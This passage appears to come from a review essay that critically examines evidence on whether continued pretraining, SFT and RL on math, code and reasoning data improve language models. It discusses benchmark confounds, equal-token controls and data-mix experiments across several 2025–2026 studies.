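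The problem persists in newer models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from November, found that the quality and length of solved examples substantially change the scores of base models. On MATH-500, examples with longer reasoning generally helped, though the amount varied by model. On harder problems, solved examples can keep a model's own reasoning too short, so the developers dropped them and used pass@k with many attempts. That worked well for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base but much less well for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. No single prompt is fair to every base model, so a ranking of base models may partly reflect how well the prompt suits each one.

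One of the gains in PRISM becomes a loss under different test conditions in the same paper. To analyze how the models behave, Runwal and colleagues gave three of them 200 of the MATH500 problems, told them to reason step by step, and cut answers off at 7,680 tokens.

| Model | Main test, before → after | 200-problem test, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 8B | 26.1 → 81.1 | 16.9 → 75.5 |
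| Llama-3.1 8B | 6.5 → 73.5 | 2.6 → 43.1 |
| Nemotron-H 8B | 49.5 → 76.6 | 66.6 → 61.6 |

Nemotron-H gains 27 points on the main test and loses 5 on the other. The team says long reasoning may have conflicted with the direct solutions the base model already used, and that RL later resolved the conflict. If so, the same loss should appear on the main test, but it doesn't. I would attribute the loss to the test conditions. Half of the base model's answers were 452 tokens or shorter, so the length limit can hardly have affected it. The trained model's answers were typically four times as long, so more of them would have hit the limit. The new instruction probably helped the base model, although the other two base models scored lower with it.

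Granite's math scores also depend on the version of the benchmark. The team also ran a public leaderboard's version of MATH, which has only the hardest problems and uses its own prompt. On that version, the full mix raised Granite-3.3 from 10.2% to 20.0%, a gain of about 10 points, compared with 55 on MATH500.

A base model can get a problem wrong even when it sets it up correctly, as a sample answer in the paper's appendix shows. At a car dealership, 60% of the cars are hybrids, 40% of the hybrids have only one headlight, and 216 hybrids have both. Asked for the total number of cars, Granite-3.3's base model wrote a short Python program and then answered 360, when the right answer is 600. The program sets up the correct equation, 0.36x = 216, and would have printed 600, but the model had no way to run it and made up the output. Runwal and colleagues suggest instead that the model rushed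 to an answer without reasoning through the steps. After continued pretraining, the model worked through the same equation in words, checked the result and got 600, which is a real improvement for anyone using it.

On a science question with ten options, labeled A to J, the base model added well over a hundred more, including acid rain and ozone depletion, before giving the correct letter. After continued pretraining, the model still invented extra options and gave the correct letter, then wrote out the question again and repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

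### A change of training and a change of prompt

Sometimes the prompt changes between the two scores. In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) trained a "looped" model, which uses fewer weights by passing the text through the same layers several times. It scored 35.3% on GSM8K after 210 billion tokens of general pretraining. The score rose to 83.3% after another 100 billion tokens of instructions and responses, with the loss computed only on the responses.

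The first score comes from a plain prompt with five solved examples and the second from a chat prompt with none, a difference the team notes. Each format suits the model it was used on, so this is a reasonable way to measure what each model can do, and fairer than giving the base model a chat prompt it wasn't trained on. But comparing the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of the training, and nobody tested both models in both formats. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test for which the team reports five-example scores, the gain was about nine points.

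The same paper has a much better comparison for its main question, whether looping helps. It compares the looped model with an ordinary model that has the same number of weights, was trained on the same data through both stages, and was tested with the same prompts. The ordinary model scored 69.1% on GSM8K, 14 points below the looped model. This gap is less than a third of the 48-point rise from before to after training, though it measures the effect of the model's design, not the data.

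### Reinforcement learning from both starting points

Comparison (6) runs RL on both the base model and the trained one. This should be a fairer test, because RL gives the base model a chance to learn how to finish its answers. Runwal and colleagues did this for four of their models, with 1,000 steps of RL on math, code and science problems.

RL on the base models did little. Granite-3.3 improved on MATH500, code and science but stayed near zero on AIME. It finished behind the version given continued pretraining before RL, by about 37 points in math, 14 in code and 5 in science. Llama-3.1 and Mistral-7B showed the same pattern, and their GPQA-Diamond scores fell. Only Nemotron-H made moderate progress on AIME.

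The choice of problems favored the models with continued pretraining. To select math problems for RL, the team had the trained Granite model attempt each one 16 times and kept those it solved exactly once. The team then trained every other model, including the base models, on the same set. A model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. A model that solves a problem one time in 16 will succeed at least once in a group of 16 attempts about 64% of the time. If the base model solves it one time in 200, that drops to about 8%. The team also rewarded the models for putting their reasoning between special thinking tags, which the models with continued pretraining had already learned to use.

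In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, both choices mattered. RL failed when the problems were too hard for the base model, and strict format rewards limited what weaker base models could learn. They matched the difficulty to the model and rewarded only correct answers, using about 8,000 problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets. Mistral-Small 24B then went from 43.6% to 70.6% on MATH500 without continued pretraining. Smaller models gained less: Llama-3.1 8B rose from 13.6% to 23.0% and Mistral-7B from 4.2% to 15.8%. So IBM's conclusion probably holds for the small models, which did badly even with suitable problems, but the gap it reports is likely too large.

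After continued pretraining, RL worked well on every model. For the three models with full results, the team reports a combined average over the six tests (a later section looks at how it weights them):

| Model | Base | After continued pretraining | After RL as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 7.5 | 21.1 | 29.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.2 | 25.1 | 35.1 |
| Granite-3.3 8B | 11.2 | 29.5 | 41.8 |

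IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power*, a summary for general readers, describes these results as a lead of "29 to 42 points" over models trained with RL alone. In the paper, the final scores themselves range from 29 to 42. They are 22 to 31 points higher than the original base models' scores, and the lead over RL alone must be smaller than that gain wherever RL alone helped.

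The RL runs also help explain the earlier puzzle about science data. Before RL, Mistral-7B scored 47.7% on MATH500 with the math-and-code mix and 70.7% when the mix included science. After the same RL on math and code, both versions scored 84.2%, which suggests that the 23-point gap came from something the model could learn quickly through RL, such as finishing a long solution. On GPQA-Diamond, the science version's lead grew from 8 points to 12, and for Granite-3.3 it grew from 10 to 17, so the science data had given the models something that RL on math and code couldn't. This comparison is stronger evidence than any of the before-and-after scores because both versions had the same number of tokens and the same RL.

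Runwal and colleagues also found that continued pretraining changed more than 90% of the model's weights by at least 1%, whereas RL changed only about 5% by that much, whether or not continued pretraining had come first. They take this as a sign that the two stages work differently. That may be right, but the learning rate in continued pretraining was 100 times as high as in RL, so a large difference was to be expected.

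The best evidence that the models became better at math comes from AIME 2026, a contest held after all training had finished. Granite-3.3 scored about 33% on it at the start of RL and about 37% by the end, and Mistral-Small went from about 30% to 38%. Neither leaked questions nor lucky guesses can explain those scores. The team gives no AIME 2026 scores for the base models, but they solved less than 1% of the problems from the previous two years' contests. Better prompting would raise that figure, though hardly to 30%. It is unknown whether the improvement required 27 billion tokens of continued pretraining, or whether SFT on the reasoning traces alone would have done as well.

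## Comparisons with equal tokens or the same problems

A model that improves after training on billions of tokens of math problems might have improved just as much from training on ordinary math web pages, or from SFT on the same problems. The IBM team ran neither control for math, but Chen and colleagues ran both, comparisons (3) and (4), on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. They chose this older model because it came out before OpenWebMath, a large public collection of math web pages, so its general pretraining couldn't have included that collection.

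### Worked problems in place of math web pages

Each model trained for 25,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 105 billion tokens. Of these, 40% were general text and 60% were math. The control model's math all came from OpenWebMath. For the other models, the team replaced some or all of OpenWebMath with worked problems from public collections and proprietary sources. The problems totaled only 7.2 billion tokens, so the models trained on them repeatedly. The numbers of passes in the table are calculated from the mixing ratios and assume a full run.

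Two of the four tests come from Chinese exams, translated into English. GAOKAO has 235 questions from the 2023 and 2024 college entrance exams, and ZHONGKAO uses the 2023 high-school entrance exam.

| Problems as a share of math data | Passes over the problems | GSM8K | MATH | GAOKAO | ZHONGKAO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched Llama 2 | – | 14.4 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 16.5 | 10.1 |
| 0% | 0 | 28.2 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 30.7 | 19.1 |
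| 30% | 2.6 | 42.2 | 19.5 | 22.6 | 63.3 | 36.9 |
| 50% | 4.4 | 44.9 | 19.7 | 20.0 | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| 70% | 6.1 | 48.3 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 67.1 | 39.9 |
| 100% | 8.7 | 40.1 | 25.1 | 29.8 | 68.2 | 40.8 |

Math web pages alone raised the average by 9 points. Replacing 30% of them with problems raised it by another 18 points, with no extra training. Increasing the share of problems from 30% to 100% added only 4 more points, even though the model made more than three times as many passes over the problems.

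Worked problems look like test questions, so some of the 18 points could come from answer format. To test this, the team also fine-tuned two of the models on 1% of the problems. The model trained on math web pages rose from 19.1 to 23.7, and the one trained on a mix of web pages and problems rose from 39.5 to 43.5. The gap between them narrowed only from 20.4 points to 19.8.

The two increases are similar only on average. On MATH, the web-page model gained 2.6 points and the problem-trained model gained 7.0, while on ZHONGKAO they gained 8.7 and 2.7. The 1% of the collection used for SFT is still about 250,000 problems, which could teach some math. But using ten times as many problems for SFT raised the web-page model's average by only another 1.3 points, so most of the first increase probably came from learning to answer cleanly.

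Leaked test questions are harder to rule out. The team removed any training document that shared more than 100 bytes of text with a test, including 2,594 documents from OpenWebMath that had noticeably affected early results. Such a filter can miss a reworded or differently translated question. ZHONGKAO showed the largest gain from the problems, and several of the researchers work at TAL Education, a Chinese tutoring company, so the proprietary problems may well resemble Chinese exams.

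### Making more problems

Chen and colleagues also tried four ways of generating new training data from existing problems. The baker's problem from earlier can illustrate them:

- Response diversification asks a language model for other solutions to the same problem.
- Query expansion turns the problem and its answer into new questions, such as how many bags the baker filled if she baked 46 rolls, put 6 in each bag and had 4 left over.
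- Retrospective enhancement inserts a later step too early and then takes it back. The solution might start adding the 4 leftover rolls before working out that the bags hold 42.
- Tutorship amplification has a weak model attempt the problem and a stronger one check the work. If the weak model writes 7 × 6 = 48, the stronger one points out the error and finishes the solution from there.

The team added each type of data to the same control mix, which already contained the original problems.

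| Added data | Tokens added (billions) | MATH | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.12 | 39.50 |
| Response diversification | 6.82 | 23.22 | 41.30 |
| Query expansion | 4.78 | 23.08 | 42.67 |
| Retrospective enhancement | 5.04 | 21.72 | 39.12 |
| Tutorship amplification | 13.90 | 35.88 | 50.60 |

Tutorship amplification added 11 points, far more than any other method. Some of that lead may come from the size of its dataset, which was at least twice as large as any of the others, and no run used a smaller sample of it. The stronger model's skill at math may also account for some of the lead. Retrospective enhancement added nothing, possibly because the mistakes in its data are unlike those a model would make.

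The team then applied what it had learned to Llama 3 8B, whose average rose from 32.9 to 70.6. This is comparison (1) again, so the gain includes the effects of everything that changed. The new model outscored Qwen2.5-72B on GAOKAO (60.4% to 56.6%) but trailed it by 9 points on GSM8K. This also suggests that the training problems were especially similar to Chinese exams.

### The same problems used for SFT

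For comparison (4), the team applied SFT to the model trained on math web pages, using the 7.2 billion tokens of problems, and also tried smaller shares of them.

| Where the problems went | Share used for SFT | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0% | 19.1 |
| SFT only | 1% | 23.7 |
| SFT only | 10% | 25.0 |
| SFT only | 20% | 27.7 |
| SFT only | 50% | 31.9 |
| SFT only | 100% | 35.6 |
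| Continued pretraining | 0% | 39.5 |
| Continued pretraining | 1% | 43.5 |

The fair baseline is 23.7, the score of a model that has learned the answer format but little else from the problems. SFT on all the problems raised the score by 11.9 points, 60% of the 19.8-point gain from putting them in continued pretraining. Even without any SFT, the model trained on the problems in continued pretraining scored 4 points higher than the one trained on them in SFT.

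SFT was still improving with more problems, gaining 3.7 points when trained on all of them instead of half. If each further doubling added as much, SFT would need about four times as many problems to catch up.

The SFT recipe did worse at math in Chen and colleagues' comparison, and they conclude that SFT has a clear disadvantage in learning math. However, the two recipes differ in several ways besides the training stage.

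One difference is the number of passes over the problems. The best SFT checkpoint usually came after about two passes, whereas continued pretraining made about 4.4 if the problems were half of the math data, or 6.1 if they were 70%. The paper doesn't give the ratio for this model, but the model's scores are closest to those of the 70% model in the first table.

The first table also allows a rough estimate of how much the extra passes helped. With 2.6 passes, close to the number in SFT, continued pretraining reached 36.9. Adding 4 points for the 1% of SFT gives about 41, a gain of 17 points over the starting point of 23.7. SFT's gain of 11.9 points would be about 70% of that. The extra passes therefore explain some of the difference, but probably less than half.

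The difference in learning rates is a more serious problem. The rate fell from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ in continued pretraining and from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ in SFT. The model may have learned less from the problems in SFT simply because it took smaller steps. The team didn't report an SFT run at the higher rate, which would have tested this.

SFT also used the problems alone, while continued pretraining mixed them with general text and math web pages. This difference seems to have mattered. In a smaller experiment with 0.83 billion tokens of middle-school problems, SFT lowered the GSM8K score by 5.5 points, whereas continued pretraining raised it by 1.2. With high-school problems, both methods lowered it, SFT by 9.1 points and continued pretraining by 4.2. Both methods raised scores on the exam that matched the training problems, but SFT did worse on GSM8K, the test least like them.

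The choice of checkpoint, discussed earlier, favored SFT. The SFT model also had the advantage of 14 to 22 billion more training tokens in total, because its SFT followed a full run of continued pretraining. For a developer with a weak base model and a large stock of problems, the evidence favors using the problems in continued pretraining. It is much weaker evidence on whether the next-token loss itself teaches math better than the SFT loss does.

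### Easy and hard problems

To find out where the difference came from, the team sorted 5 billion tokens of problems by the number of steps in the solution, counting one to three steps as easy and eight or more as hard.

| Training problems | Used in | Average of four tests | Easy test questions | Hard test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.11 | 14.9 | 4.9 |
| Easy | SFT | 27.03 | 22.5 | 6.9 |
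| Easy | Continued pretraining | 30.79 | 27.6 | 6.3 |
| Hard | SFT | 29.66 | 24.4 | 6.8 |
| Hard | Continued pretraining | 41.51 | 35.8 | 9.3 |

Continued pretraining led SFT by less than 4 points with easy problems and by almost 12 with hard ones. The real lead with hard problems is probably larger, because neither model received the separate 1% of SFT to teach answer format, and only the SFT model had practice in answering cleanly.

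The set of easy problems has about 1.15 billion tokens and the set of hard problems about 2.05 billion, because long solutions take more text. This difference in size could partly explain why hard problems worked better in both stages, but it doesn't explain as easily why the advantage of continued pretraining tripled.

Training on hard problems mostly improved results on easy test questions. The best model gained 21 points on easy questions and 4.5 on hard ones. It averaged 2 points higher than the model whose continued pretraining included all 7.2 billion tokens of problems, so more than two thirds of the collection may have added little.

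### A stricter control on smaller models

Liu and colleagues used a control that Chen and colleagues lacked, a model that continued training on general web text only. They trained models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1 billion weights, on 128 billion tokens each. For most of the models, they replaced part of the web text with one of five other kinds of text from some point onward. They then applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to all the models, with five random seeds and a search for good settings for each checkpoint.

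The results are losses on held-out examples, not benchmark accuracy. The table gives the change in loss after SFT for the largest model, compared with the control. Negative numbers are better.

| Text mixed in | Share of the mix | Python code | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 20% | −0.286 | −0.015 |
| Math problems | 12% | 0.000 | −0.091 |
| Instructions | 5% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Knowledge questions | 20% | 0.000 | +0.001 |
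| Higher-quality web text | 20% | +0.001 | +0.001 |

Training on code lowered the loss on code and, slightly, on GSM8K. Training on math lowered the loss on math but had no effect on code, and the other three kinds of text had no visible effect on code or math. On a dataset of general instructions and another of science questions, no mix changed the loss by more than 0.02.

Extra training can't explain the two large improvements, because the control was trained on the same number of tokens. The improvements also remained after SFT, so they weren't just an early advantage that the control could quickly make up. The study is one of the clearest demonstrations that the content of the added text matters.

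The sizes of the effects are harder to compare because the models trained on different amounts of each kind of data. Code entered the mix after about 13 billion tokens and math after about 42 billion, because the team had less math data and didn't want to repeat it. The code model trained on about 23 billion tokens of code, and the math model on about 10 billion tokens of math. The instruction model trained on only about 2 billion tokens of instructions, which may be the only reason it showed no effect.

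A drop of 0.286 in loss means that the model gives the correct next token about 33% more probability on average, since $e^{0.286} \approx 1.33$. For math, the drop of 0.091 means about 10% more. These figures don't measure how many more problems the model solves, because it could get better at predicting the wording of a GSM8K solution while still making mistakes in the arithmetic. A model with a billion weights probably solves very few of these problems, given that Llama 2 with 7 billion solved only 14% before any math training.

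Some evidence suggests that wording matters. The team measured how similar each added text was to the SFT data by token frequency alone, then subtracted the similarity of ordinary web text to the same data. This difference had a correlation of 0.87 with the improvement in the smallest model and a weaker one in larger models. Token frequencies don't show whether an argument is correct, so much of the improvement may come from familiar vocabulary and notation.

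### How much general text to keep

Liu and colleagues also tried switching entirely to code or math in their two smallest models. In the 160-million-weight model, the loss on Python code was 2.314 for the control, 2.134 with 20% code and 2.219 with only code. The loss on GSM8K was 1.163 for the control, 1.114 with 12% math and 1.159 with only math. Keeping some general text gave the lowest loss in both cases, and the same was true in the 70-million-weight model.

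The team recommends a mixture over purely specialized data for this reason, but the models also switched data at different times. The code mixture began after 13 billion tokens, the switch to pure code came after 83 billion, and the switch for math came after 105 billion. Because the team found that large shares of code work badly late in training, the late start may explain much of the poor result. Most developers who continue training a finished model can only start late, so a small share of specialized text may still be safer for them.

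The general text may also limit forgetting. Liu and colleagues give an upper bound on how much SFT can raise the loss on general text:

$$J_P(\theta_K) - J_P(\theta_0) \;\le\; -\eta \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\langle \nabla J_P(\theta_k), \nabla J_T(\theta_k) \big\rangle \;+\; L_P\,\eta\,\big(J_T(\theta_0) - J_T^{\star}\big)$$

$J_P$ is the loss on general text and $J_T$ is the loss on the SFT data. SFT starts from weights $\theta_0$ and reaches $\theta_K$ after $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$. $J_T^{\star}$ is the lowest loss that any weights could reach on the SFT data, and $L_P$ is an upper bound on how quickly the slope of $J_P$ can change.

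The first term on the right depends on whether the SFT data and general text move the weights in the same direction. The term is negative if they do, because a step that helps with the SFT data also helps with general text, and positive if they conflict, which allows more forgetting. The second term depends on how much the model still has to learn when SFT starts.

The second term comes from adding up the errors in a straight-line estimate of the change in general-text loss. For one step, the estimate is off by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}L_P\eta^2\|\nabla J_T\|^2$. If the learning rate is small enough, the same step lowers the SFT loss by at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta\|\nabla J_T\|^2$. The SFT loss can't fall by more than $J_T(\theta_0) - J_T^{\star}$ in total, so the sum of the errors is limited too.

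Continued pretraining changes only the starting weights $\theta_0$. If it brings them closer to the SFT data, the bound's second term shrinks and the model has less to unlearn. But the bound is only an upper limit, so lowering it doesn't guarantee less forgetting. It also assumes plain gradient descent, while the team trained its models with AdamW.

The experiments fit the theory only partly. After SFT on GSM8K, the billion-parameter model with math in its data mix had a general-text loss 0.116 lower than the control. After SFT on Python, the model with code in its mix had a loss only 0.005 lower, although code had brought by far the largest improvement on the SFT data. The conflict term may explain the difference, but the team didn't measure it directly.

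### The same pages with reasoning added

Some newer studies keep the source text the same and have a language model write out the thinking behind it. The added reasoning makes the text longer, so a fair comparison has to match the number of tokens rather than pages.

In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared versions of Llama 3.2 3B trained on equal numbers of tokens. They took math and educational web pages and asked a small reasoning model to think through each one as an expert would. In one example, the original text is a single sentence stating that 890 is the largest whole number n for which n³ + 100 is divisible by n + 10, and the generated text explains why in about a thousand tokens. They trained one model on 40 billion tokens of pages with this kind of text attached and another on 40 billion tokens of the pages alone. They then gave both models,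 and a third with no continued pretraining, the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on reasoning traces.

| Before SFT | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No continued pretraining | 59.8 | 5.8 | 45.7 | 13.9 | 32.8 |
| Pages alone | 59.8 | 5.0 | 36.0 | 5.7 | 34.0 |
| Pages with reasoning | 72.0 | 11.7 | 64.6 | 18.7 | 37.7 |

Training on the web pages alone did not improve math and made the model worse at code. Adding reasoning to the pages raised MATH-500 by 12 points over both the pages-only model and the SFT-only model. It raised HumanEval by 29 points over the pages-only model and 19 over the SFT-only model, so about a third of the 29-point gain is due to the pages lowering the baseline's score.

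The team also trained two models with 8 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. The model trained on text with added reasoning scored 50.1% on GSM8K, compared with 19.2% for the model trained on plain text, although the plain-text model had trained on about three times as many pages. In another pair of runs, the team limited the source text to 10 billion tokens and trained each model for 40 billion. The plain-text model therefore trained on all of its text four times, and it scored 6.7% on GSM8K, compared with 30.5% for the model with added reasoning. These runs show that the benefit doesn't depend on a particular starting model, although they aren't continued pretraining.

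In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on Llama 3 8B, training each model on 10.5 billion tokens. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b insert thoughts throughout the pages rather than add them at the end. They then trained each model with the same RL on math problems.

| Continued pretraining | GSM8K, before → after RL | MATH500, before → after RL |
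|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 → 21.7 | 1.1 → 10.4 |
| Pages alone | 15.6 → 33.4 | 8.2 → 16.5 |
| Pages with thoughts | 40.8 → 71.6 | 24.3 → 41.0 |

The model trained on pages with added thoughts scored 25 points higher on GSM8K than the model trained on the pages alone, and the lead grew to 38 points after RL. If the lead had come only from answer format, RL should have narrowed it.

The low scores in the first row should be read with caution. When Chen and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B without further training and kept the better of two prompts, it scored 58.4% on GSM8K, not the 1.2% in the table. That is also far above the 33.4% that the model trained on pages alone reached after RL, so the RL in this study clearly didn't bring out everything the weaker models could do. The best score in the table is a gain of 13 points over 58.4%, rather than 70 over 1.2%.

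The benefit also depends on the starting model's earlier training. On Qwen3-8B, a much stronger model, both kinds of text lowered the math scores. GSM8K fell from 90.7% to 82.2% with the pages alone and to 63.9% with thoughts added, and MATH500 fell from 74.9% to 62.1% and 57.3%, respectively. A further stage of RL, in which the model generated reasoning before predicting the next part of a page, brought both scores almost back to their original levels. Tan and colleagues call the drop surprising. One possible reason is that Qwen3 had already trained on better reasoning than the thoughts contained, so training on the new text made its reasoning worse.

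### Reasoning or a better teacher

All these studies use a trained model to write the reasoning, so the new model may be learning from that model's knowledge as well as from seeing the steps spelled out. The equal-token control doesn't separate the two effects, because it uses plain web pages rather than text written by the trained model.

Wang and colleagues got better results when they replaced their 7-billion-parameter teacher with a weaker one of 1.5 billion parameters. After 40 billion tokens of continued pretraining, followed by SFT, MATH-500 rose from 72.0% with the larger teacher to 75.5% with the smaller one, and AIME 2024 rose from 11.7% to 17.7%. This suggests that the teacher's strength wasn't what mattered. However, both teachers were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which also wrote the SFT data, so continued pretraining may have helped partly by introducing the same style of reasoning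 before SFT.

In *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) used a teacher much closer to the student. The teacher was the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and the student was the base version. They collected 150,000 short passages on science and math and another 150,000 from US court opinions, and had the teacher reconstruct what the writer might have been thinking before each one. Training on the science passages alone raised the student's MMLU score from 65.8% to 67.3%, and training on the passages with thoughts raised it to 69.1%. With the legal passages, the student scored 66.7% without thoughts and 68.1% with them. The models trained with thoughts also scored higher at the same number of training tokens.

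These gains are modest, but they came from fewer than 100 million tokens per dataset, on which the students trained for six epochs. The gains were concentrated in the hardest questions, where the thoughts added about 8 points over the plain passages in both subjects. On the easiest questions, the thoughts made almost no difference. However, the test prompt included two examples with thoughts marked as in the training data, which gave the student trained on thoughts an advantage in format. It is hard to see why this advantage would appear only on difficult questions, though perhaps the other students could answer the easy ones without much reasoning.

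*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) includes a control with rewritten text, which helps separate the effect of the teacher model from the effect of the reasoning. Training on generated thoughts worked better than training on paraphrases of the original text or on an equal amount of fresh web text. Even paraphrases that included reasoning steps did much worse than the thoughts. Any benefit from having a language model clean up the text should have appeared in the paraphrases too, so the thoughts seem to add a benefit beyond that.

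### Four mixes of 10 billion tokens

Developers often compare several data mixes without a general-text control. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens in a text instead of always predicting the next one. The team trained on four mixes of 10 billion tokens each, starting each run from the same checkpoint.

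| Mix | Math (billions of tokens) | Code (billions of tokens) | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | – | 14.0 | 29.8 | 4.9 | 32.1 |
| Math-heavy | 5.0 | 0 | 44.1 | 37.6 | 3.7 | 37.9 |
| Balanced | 2.1 | 0 | 32.8 | 41.6 | 3.7 | 37.1 |
| Code-augmented | 2.0 | 1.0 | 32.8 | 41.6 | 5.5 | 37.6 |
| Code only | 0 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 30.3 | 6.1 | 30.1 |

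Math scores rose with the amount of math data. Additional training alone can't explain this, since GSM8K scores fell when the added data was only code, although that mix also left out all ordinary web text. The math data came from OLMo 2's collection, which includes the GSM8K training problems, so some of the 30-point gain may come from training on very similar problems.

The code scores provide almost no evidence, because the five models solved only 6 to 10 of HumanEval's 164 tasks. The team chose the code-augmented mix because it was the only one to improve on every test, but on HumanEval it solved just one more task. The balanced and code-augmented models have identical scores to three decimal places on three of the seven tests, which is unlikely for two separate runs and may be a copying error.

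MMLU depended on both the data mix and how many tokens were hidden during training. Scores ranged from 30.3% with code alone to 41.6% with the balanced mix. In these runs, the share of hidden tokens varied evenly between low and high. During general pretraining, the team had instead gradually raised the share to around 80%, and MMLU had declined in the second half of the run. When the team returned to heavy masking in a separate test, MMLU was 28.0%, slightly below the starting model, while GSM8K still reached 35.5%. So the new data raised the math score under either masking setting, but the 12-point rise in MMLU required both a suitable mix and fewer hidden tokens.

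## Comparisons after identical supervised fine-tuning

In comparison (5), both models receive the same SFT before testing, which removes most of the base model's disadvantage in answer format. The remaining lead is a closer estimate of what a developer would gain from continued pretraining in a finished model, though its size depends heavily on the SFT data.

### Fifty billion tokens of math text

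Qi and colleagues trained more than 100 small models from scratch for EvoLM, so they knew exactly what text each model had seen. Their continued-pretraining experiments start from a model with 1 billion weights, pretrained on 160 billion tokens of educational web pages. They continued training it on FineMath, a collection of mathematical texts, problems and solutions, either alone or mixed with some of the earlier web pages (replay). For SFT, they then made one pass over 100,000 variations on GSM8K and MATH problems, with solutions written by a Qwen math model. The table gives the results on GSM8K-Platinum, a version of GSM8K with fewer labeling errors.

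| Web pages (billions of tokens) | Math text (billions of tokens) | GSM8K-Platinum after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.04 |
| 0 | 50 | 19.27 |
| 1.6 | 48.4 | 16.21 |
| 8 | 42 | 21.01 |
| 16 | 34 | 15.22 |

Continued pretraining added 9 to 15 points. However, the model without it had trained on 50 billion fewer tokens, and no model trained on an extra 50 billion tokens of web pages for comparison.

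Other runs suggest that the missing tokens matter little. Doubling general pretraining from 160 to 320 billion tokens, while keeping the later stages the same, raised the average of GSM8K-Platinum and MATH only from 12.8% to 14.1%. If 160 billion more tokens of web pages add 1.3 points, 50 billion are unlikely to add 9. But these models had all also trained on the math text, so the effect of more web pages without it remains uncertain.

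The differences between the mixes are less reliable. The best mix had 16% web pages, more than the roughly 5% replay that Qi and colleagues recommend, and the mix closest to their recommendation, with 3%, scored lower than the one with no replay. With about 1,300 questions, a score near 20% has a standard error of about 1.1 points from the choice of questions alone, so the best mix's 1.7-point lead over pure math text could be chance. Scores fall, rise and fall again as replay increases, which looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of replay.

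The team also held replay at 8 billion tokens and varied the amount of math text. The average of the two math tests rose from about 5% with 2 billion tokens of math to about 12% with 32 billion, then leveled off. The only evidence for this plateau is the step from 32 to 42 billion tokens, and FineMath has only about 50 billion in total.

The plateau may also depend on the size of the model. A model with 4 billion weights averaged 22.0% after the same three stages of training, compared with 12.8% for the smaller one. The larger models had all been through continued pretraining, so this comparison doesn't show how much they gained from it.

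The SFT was very light. The team cut examples off at 2,048 tokens, so the 100,000 examples came to at most 0.2 billion tokens. For a model already trained on math text, math scores kept rising until about eight passes through the examples. The team didn't try repeated passes on the model without continued pretraining, which had more left to learn and might have closed some of the gap.

### Code and logic scores after math training

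EvoLM includes four tests outside math: CRUXEval for code, BoardgameQA for logic, TabMWP for word problems about tables, and StrategyQA for yes-or-no questions that combine several facts. The average score on the four also rose as Qi and colleagues added math text, and they concluded that math training carries over to other kinds of reasoning. They report only the average, so we can't tell whether code or logic improved.

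The average scores after SFT were also low, at 23.8% for the 1-billion-weight model and 27.9% for the 4-billion-weight model. A model that guessed at random on BoardgameQA and StrategyQA and got nothing right on the other two tests would average about 21%.

The appendix includes sample answers from a version of the smaller model that had also been trained with RL, and some of them are correct despite faulty working. In one math problem, a customer pays for a $70 hat with four $20 bills. The model calculates 70 − 80 = −10, then gives the correct answer, 10.

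In a logic problem, the model's answer treats a football 32 inches across as fitting in a box 26.7 inches wide. The reasoning then rules out the one rule that would prove the claim, but the final answer is still "True", which is correct. Both answers get full marks.

### Reasoning data from the start

*Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) tested much larger models at NVIDIA, but added the reasoning data during general pretraining, so it is related evidence rather than a test of continued pretraining. Its advantage is that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

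The team trained four models with 8 billion weights from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. The baseline used only a general corpus, which already contained math and code. For the other three, 20% of the tokens, or about 200 billion, came from questions with worked answers. One model drew them from a diverse set of 336 billion tokens covering math, code, science and general topics, whose answers averaged about 550 tokens. Another used a high-quality set of 1.2 million examples, whose reasoning traces averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The third used a mixture of both sets.

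| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average before SFT | Average after SFT on the high-quality set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| High-quality | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Diverse | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Mixed | 64.1 | 51.0 |

The averages are lower after SFT because the test set is harder. It adds AIME and LiveCodeBench and leaves out some easy tests. All three models trained on reasoning data kept a clear lead over the baseline.

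Akter and colleagues conclude that scale and diversity matter more than quality in pretraining. Two features of the experiment could also explain why the high-quality set did worst. Its examples average 10,000 tokens and total about 12 billion, so the model must have gone through the set roughly 16 times to reach 200 billion. The models also trained on at most 8,192 tokens at a time, less than the average example, so many solutions would have lost their ending or been separated from their question.

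The mixed model scored the same as the diverse one before SFT and 4.3 points higher afterwards. The team calls this a latent benefit of the high-quality data. But the mixed model had already trained on the examples used for SFT and the diverse model hadn't, so the gain may come from the extra training on them. On MATH-500, the mixed model was behind before SFT (59.6% to 68.4%) and ahead afterwards (90.9% to 87.5%).

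### Whether the lead grew

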